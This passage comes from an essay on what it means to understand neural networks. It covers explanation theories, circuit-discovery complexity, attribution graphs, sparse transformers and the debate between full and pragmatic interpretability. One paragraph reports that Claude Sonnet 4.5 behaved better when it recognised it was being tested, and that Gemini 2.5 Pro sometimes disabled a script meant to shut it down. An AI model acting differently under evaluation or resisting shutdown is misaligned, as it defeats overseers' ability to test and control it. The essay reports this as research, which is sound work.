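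Churchland's remarks about weights and regions of activation space fit this pattern. Churchland explains changes in concepts by the weights and people's similar behaviour by the regions. McCauley found some tension between these explanations, since the regions are also Churchland's nearest equivalent to concepts. By Yablo's rule the two explanations are compatible, because they concern different effects. Differently wired people can share a reaction, so weights are too specific to explain it. Regions leave out detail needed to explain what a network will learn next.

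The rule also helps with an older dispute. In 1991 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if a network stores all its beliefs in the same weights, every belief contributes to every action, so nobody can pick out one belief as the cause. Paul Smolensky replied that separate beliefs do appear when people look at the activation space instead of the list of numbers, but he still thought that only the units and weights cause anything. Yablo's rule gives no reason for that restriction. When many slightly different patterns would have produced the same action, the region of activation space containing them is a better candidate for its cause than the exact pattern. A unit's exact activation is the better candidate when the effect is the reading on a meter wired to that unit.

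Somebody still has to choose which effect to explain, and the rule can only rank candidates that people have already thought of. The rule is also about causes, so it is of little use to anyone who, like Hempel, hoped to explain things without them.

### What a prototype has to be about

The strongest argument against combining the accounts is Craver's, that Churchland's account and the mechanists' would not have equal standing. Craver accepts that human understanding may well work by bringing a case under a general representation, which seems to let Churchland's account cover the psychology while the mechanists' covers the world.

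Brains also use patterns of activation to keep people upright, move their eyes and release hormones, so the activation of a prototype can't be what distinguishes understanding from everything else a brain does. A theory of understanding must also specify what the prototype has to be about, whether causes, mechanisms, laws or something else. Craver's example is Ike, a bookmaker who belongs to a gang, weighs 210 pounds, plays the guitar and idolises Johnny Ramone. Anyone who knows Ike well has all of this in their prototype of him. His gang may help explain why he takes bets, and his idol why he plays the guitar, but the activation pattern doesn't indicate which fact is relevant to which question. People have to find that out by looking at what made a difference in Ike's life.

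Once someone adds the missing condition to the prototype account, that condition alone separates understanding from the illusion of it, and the prototype only describes how a brain stores the result. Hempel's account has the same problem. Requiring the premises to cite causes prevents a flagpole's shadow from explaining the flagpole's height, but then the causes determine which deductions explain. A combined account would therefore be the ontic account with some logic and psychology added.

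Several philosophers reject the ontic account. Peña and Wright (2023) object that nobody can sort good explanations from bad ones before settling what explanations are. Wright and Van Eck, in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, give three arguments against the ontic account, and Sheredos, in *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation*, replies that all three are circular. Craver's argument doesn't depend on the claim that weights or ions literally explain things. Even if only representations explain, people still have to say which representations are correct, and they can't do that by examining the representations alone.

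A better reply is that Craver's standard doesn't identify what people lack when they have a network's weights. On the ontic account, the explanation of every output is already in the running machine, so whatever is missing must be missing from the people. Churchland tried to say what that is. But suppose two researchers have equally rich prototypes of the small network, and neither has thought of the other's idea. One believes that h1 lowers the output when both inputs are on, and the other believes that h2 does. Both prototypes fit all four rows of the table, and both researchers feel they understand the network. When someone removes h2, the output rises from 0 to 2, which shows that only the second researcher was right.

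## How much of a large model could people come to understand?

People can settle an argument about the small network by removing a hidden unit, and they can keep the whole network in mind, which nobody can do with a large language model. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a network trained on a complicated task may have no description that is short enough for a person to understand and can still perform the task.

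Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similar list of rules for Go, though people have long tried to write one. Lillicrap and Kording think that however many rules someone wrote down, the ones left out would still matter a great deal. They expect the same to be true of recognising objects. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a network has to store them to match what people know.

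On this view, people can understand the recipe for a network, which consists of the architecture (the layout of units and layers), the measure of error that training reduces, and the learning rule. The recipe fits into a few pages of code. Someone who knows it can vary it to build other networks, while someone who has only the weights can do little except run the network on the task it already performs.

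### Does the knowledge in a network compress?

In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks were unreadable. But parameter count is a poor guide to readability, since people can describe the large curve circuit in InceptionV1 in a few sentences.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument about Go also proves less than it seems to, because players can apply the same rule at every move. They put the number of reasonably likely games at about 10^1600 and say that knowledge which merely halves that number is useless. Singling out one game would take about 5,300 halvings. But in a game of 800 moves, a rule that halved the sensible options at each move would halve the number of games 800 times, and the rule might fit into one sentence.

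The recipe leaves out things people want to know. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) describes an image classifier that mistook snowy landscapes for wolves because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. The same code trained on other photographs would not have made this mistake. The short statement "all the wolves stood in snow" is enough to predict the error, even though, as Lillicrap and Kording point out, nobody can take in the training data as a whole.

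They also doubt that a network has quantities like the temperature and pressure of a gas, which summarise billions of atoms. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep no trace of their past for long, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything the animal has learned. Simon and colleagues compare networks with gases only for aggregate quantities, and also think the obstacle is complexity, since nothing about a network is hidden.

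### Finding a circuit

Even if part of a network has a short description, someone has to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much work that takes in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. In one version of the problem, the researcher is given a network, one input and a size limit, and looks for a set of units within that limit that gives the same output as the full network on that input when the other units are removed.

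Finding the smallest circuit by trying every set of hidden units is easy with two units, because there are only four sets. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. It therefore has a fast general method only if every other NP-complete problem does, and most computer scientists expect that none of them do. The difficulty remains for networks with fewer layers, and even if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest.

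A circuit for one input may also explain little about the network. In the small network, h1 alone is enough to give 1 when one input is on. When both are on, the smallest circuit has no hidden units, because a network without them also outputs 0. A circuit needs both units only if it must give the right output for all four rows. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a circuit that works for every possible input is harder still, and they think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one set of data often fail on another.

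They also found an easier problem that is still worth solving. A researcher can remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining units give the right output and include at least one whose removal would change it, though others may be useless. With 300 units, this takes at most 300 runs. A popular automated method works similarly, which would explain why it often finds circuits that are partly right but larger than necessary.

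These are worst-case results, and they don't show that the networks people train are among the hard ones. If the usual conjecture holds, no method used by people or AI systems is both fast and correct for every network. But engineers routinely solve large cases of satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the one-input circuit problem into it. They grant that trained networks might have a structure that makes the problem easier, but read the experiments so far as evidence against this. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. A circuit that takes a computer a year to find could still be simple enough, with only two units, for a person to understand in a minute.

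### What researchers can read so far

In the best-known attempt to understand a commercial model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They built a stand-in for the model with 30 million features in place of its ordinary units, then produced attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

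One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". There is also a shortcut that skips the Texas step. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This bears on the argument about compression. A model can't derive from any principle that Austin is the capital of Texas, so it has to store that fact. But Lindsey and colleagues found the same two steps, identifying the state and then its capital, for a prompt about Oakland, and a person can understand those steps without knowing any capitals. Some of what a network stores may be a long list of facts that it retrieves by a few methods, and people need to understand only the methods.

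Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs are built from a stand-in that doesn't fully match the model, so each one includes "error nodes" for the difference, which nobody can interpret. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they don't explain why it drew on one word and not another.

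A circuit may also be only one of several ways a model reaches the same answer. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare a language model to a jury whose members change every morning and leave their notes on a table. No juror understands the whole case, and if some were absent, others would do their work. If models work like this, a researcher who finds one circuit behind an answer has seldom found everything that contributes to it.

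Another approach is to train models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be 0. In the sparsest model, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

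For instance, a model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit responds to any opening mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

A second circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested, with two. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the model writes two brackets if the average exceeds 0.2. Two open brackets among eight tokens give an average of 0.25, so the model correctly writes two. Among 20 tokens they give an average of only 0.1, so it wrongly writes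 one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and they did. Long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is strong evidence of understanding, because the model's success on short lists gave no reason to expect the failure.

Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand, which they picked because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models. They also concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply, which is also Lillicrap and Kording's worry. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret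 a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

### Full understanding or useful findings?

Leo Gao still wants to understand networks completely. In a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares studying a model from the outside to looking for a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little and may mislead, whereas a debugger lets the programmer look inside and can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao adds that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing whether it will work on future models. According to the essay, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao and others can think of, and full understanding "might not even be possible".

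Neel Nanda led the work on the clock mechanism for addition, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that they had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering in favour of problems on which they can measure progress. He said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

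The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activity, which didn't require finding a circuit, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they clarified this in the prompt, the model complied every time.

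The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. They still think autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

Both positions have been challenged. A commenter on the DeepMind essay objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that people can build leading AI systems that are understandable, though Goodfire is a company with a commercial interest in being right. A commenter on Gao's essay replied that no human can keep all the detail of a model in mind. The commenter argued that looking up the relevant part for each question doesn't solve this, because a person would also have to show that nothing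 elsewhere in the model changes the answer.

For example, suppose the nine-number network had a third hidden unit, max(0, x1 + x2 − 10), with an output weight of 100. As long as the inputs add up to 10 or less, the unit outputs 0 and "the count minus twice the excess" is exactly right. With inputs of 6 and 5, that description gives −9, but the network outputs 91. The extra unit is easy to spot in a network this small, but people would have to search all of a large model to find one like it.

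The commenter seems right about guarantees. But Gao and colleagues predicted the failure on long lists without knowing what most of the model was doing, and Nanda's team would also call that a useful finding. The two camps disagree more about whether fuller understanding is worth working for than about what partial understanding can do.

### Explanations that AI systems write

Both camps expect AI systems to help. *ADAG* (2026) describes a program that traces an attribution graph, sorts its parts into 64 groups and has a language model describe each group. Its test case was the circuit for state capitals, which people had already worked out by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also has language models do the labelling. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports an average "replacement" score of 0.53 on two capitals circuits, which means, roughly, that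 about half of the prompt's influence on the answer passed through the features its program had selected.

If a person can follow an explanation, it doesn't matter who wrote it. Someone who learns from an AI system that h2 measures the excess can work out what changing the weight of −2 would do, just as they could if a colleague had told them. But a person can't follow an explanation with a million steps and can only consult the system. They are then in the same position as someone who runs the network to answer what-if questions, and Beisbart would say that neither understands the network on their own.

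Most cases would probably fall in between. A reader might follow the outline of a long explanation, and any step they chose to examine, well enough to answer some questions unaided. Lillicrap and Kording also raise the possibility that superhuman AI systems will understand networks that people never can. People would then be like patients who have good reason to take the medicine an excellent doctor prescribes but can't explain why it works.

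People could still check many claims about a large model. A circuit for one input may be very hard to find, but testing a proposed circuit takes one run of the model, and so does testing a prediction about what removing a unit will do. It is much harder to check that no input will trigger a particular behaviour. People would need a proof that a simple, separate program could verify, or they would have to trust the system's claim without checking it.

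### Sharing the work

Biologists together seem to understand a great deal about the human body, though no single biologist understands all of it. They can divide the work because each needs only a few facts from the others. A kidney specialist has to know the pressure of the blood reaching the kidney, but not how heart muscle contracts.

Whether people could divide a network this way depends on how many connections run between one person's part and the rest. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses nine, so one person could examine the other 32. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without using examples of the task as a guide.

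If a large model consisted of a million circuits, and each took a day to understand, a thousand researchers could study them all in about four years. Each researcher would know a thousand circuits, but that would not be enough to work out which circuits were active on a particular prompt and how they affected one another. Queloz and Beckmann observe that when a person explains something well, others can usually count on that person to predict and diagnose well too, but that this inference is unsafe with language models. It would also be unsafe with such a team. One member might explain perfectly how the model counts brackets while the team could not predict how it would answer a medical question.

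### Is it a mistake to look for rules?

Demichelis thinks part of this search is confused. The argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that people need to interpret a rule before they can apply it. If the interpretation is another rule, that needs interpreting too, and so on without end. People learn to use "cat" from examples and correction, and Demichelis says that networks learn in a similar way. On this view, people who look for the rule by which a network tells cats from dogs are looking for something that neither people nor networks have.

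The small network provides an example that supports Demichelis. It is unclear whether the label "exactly one input is on" applies when the inputs are 2 and 0. A person could add that any positive input counts as on, but someone could then ask about inputs of 0.001. Short verbal rules leave such gaps, and there may be no short rule for "cat".

But the network doesn't have to interpret the phrase, because its weights fix the output. Wittgenstein's regress concerns what makes it *correct* to call something a cat. Researchers who trace a circuit ask what makes the network produce the word, and that question has an answer even when the word is wrong. A network that learns only from examples can also use a method that people can write down, as Nanda and colleagues' networks do for addition. Demichelis would accept some of this, since the article defends interpretation and rejects only the hope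 of an explanation that leaves nothing ambiguous.

### What each kind of result is good for

People who ask for an understandable model usually have a practical aim, such as predicting what it will do in new conditions, repairing a fault, or ruling out a dangerous behaviour.

| | Predict behaviour in new conditions | Repair a fault | Rule out a dangerous behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A law of training | Yes, for averages such as the error of a larger model | Yes, for faults in training | No |
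| A type | Yes, for cases like those that define it | It suggests where to look | No |
| A circuit | Yes, where that circuit controls the output | Yes | Only if nothing else can produce the behaviour |
| A proof | Yes, for every input it covers | It can show that a repair keeps a bound | Yes, if someone can state the behaviour exactly |

An engineer whose training run becomes unstable can use the law about sharpness to choose a smaller learning rate. The law doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the finished model will ever give instructions for making poison, because a model can perform very well on average and still, in rare cases, produce a disastrous output.

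Types can also help people design better networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post from Stanford, credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. The designers could see that their models lacked something like an induction head without knowing every weight of one.

Someone who knows the bracket circuit can explain why long lists go wrong and identify the averaging step as the part to change. But people can sometimes fix a fault with less understanding. Clearer wording stopped Gemini from disabling the script, although the model itself did not change.

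Only a proof could rule out a behaviour for every input, and compact proofs have so far worked only for very small networks. Even with better mathematics, we could only prove a property that is written as a condition a program can check, such as "the output never exceeds 1". Nobody knows how to write "the model never deceives its user" in that form.

Gao and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which is to understand a model on a narrow range of prompts that matter for safety, such as ones that invite deception. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into the activity of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to write the other mark. They propose training a bridged sparse model in the same way for the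 safety-related prompts. People might then be able to read everything the sparse model does on those prompts. Their conclusions would hold for the ordinary model only as far as the bridges were accurate, and would not cover prompts outside the range.
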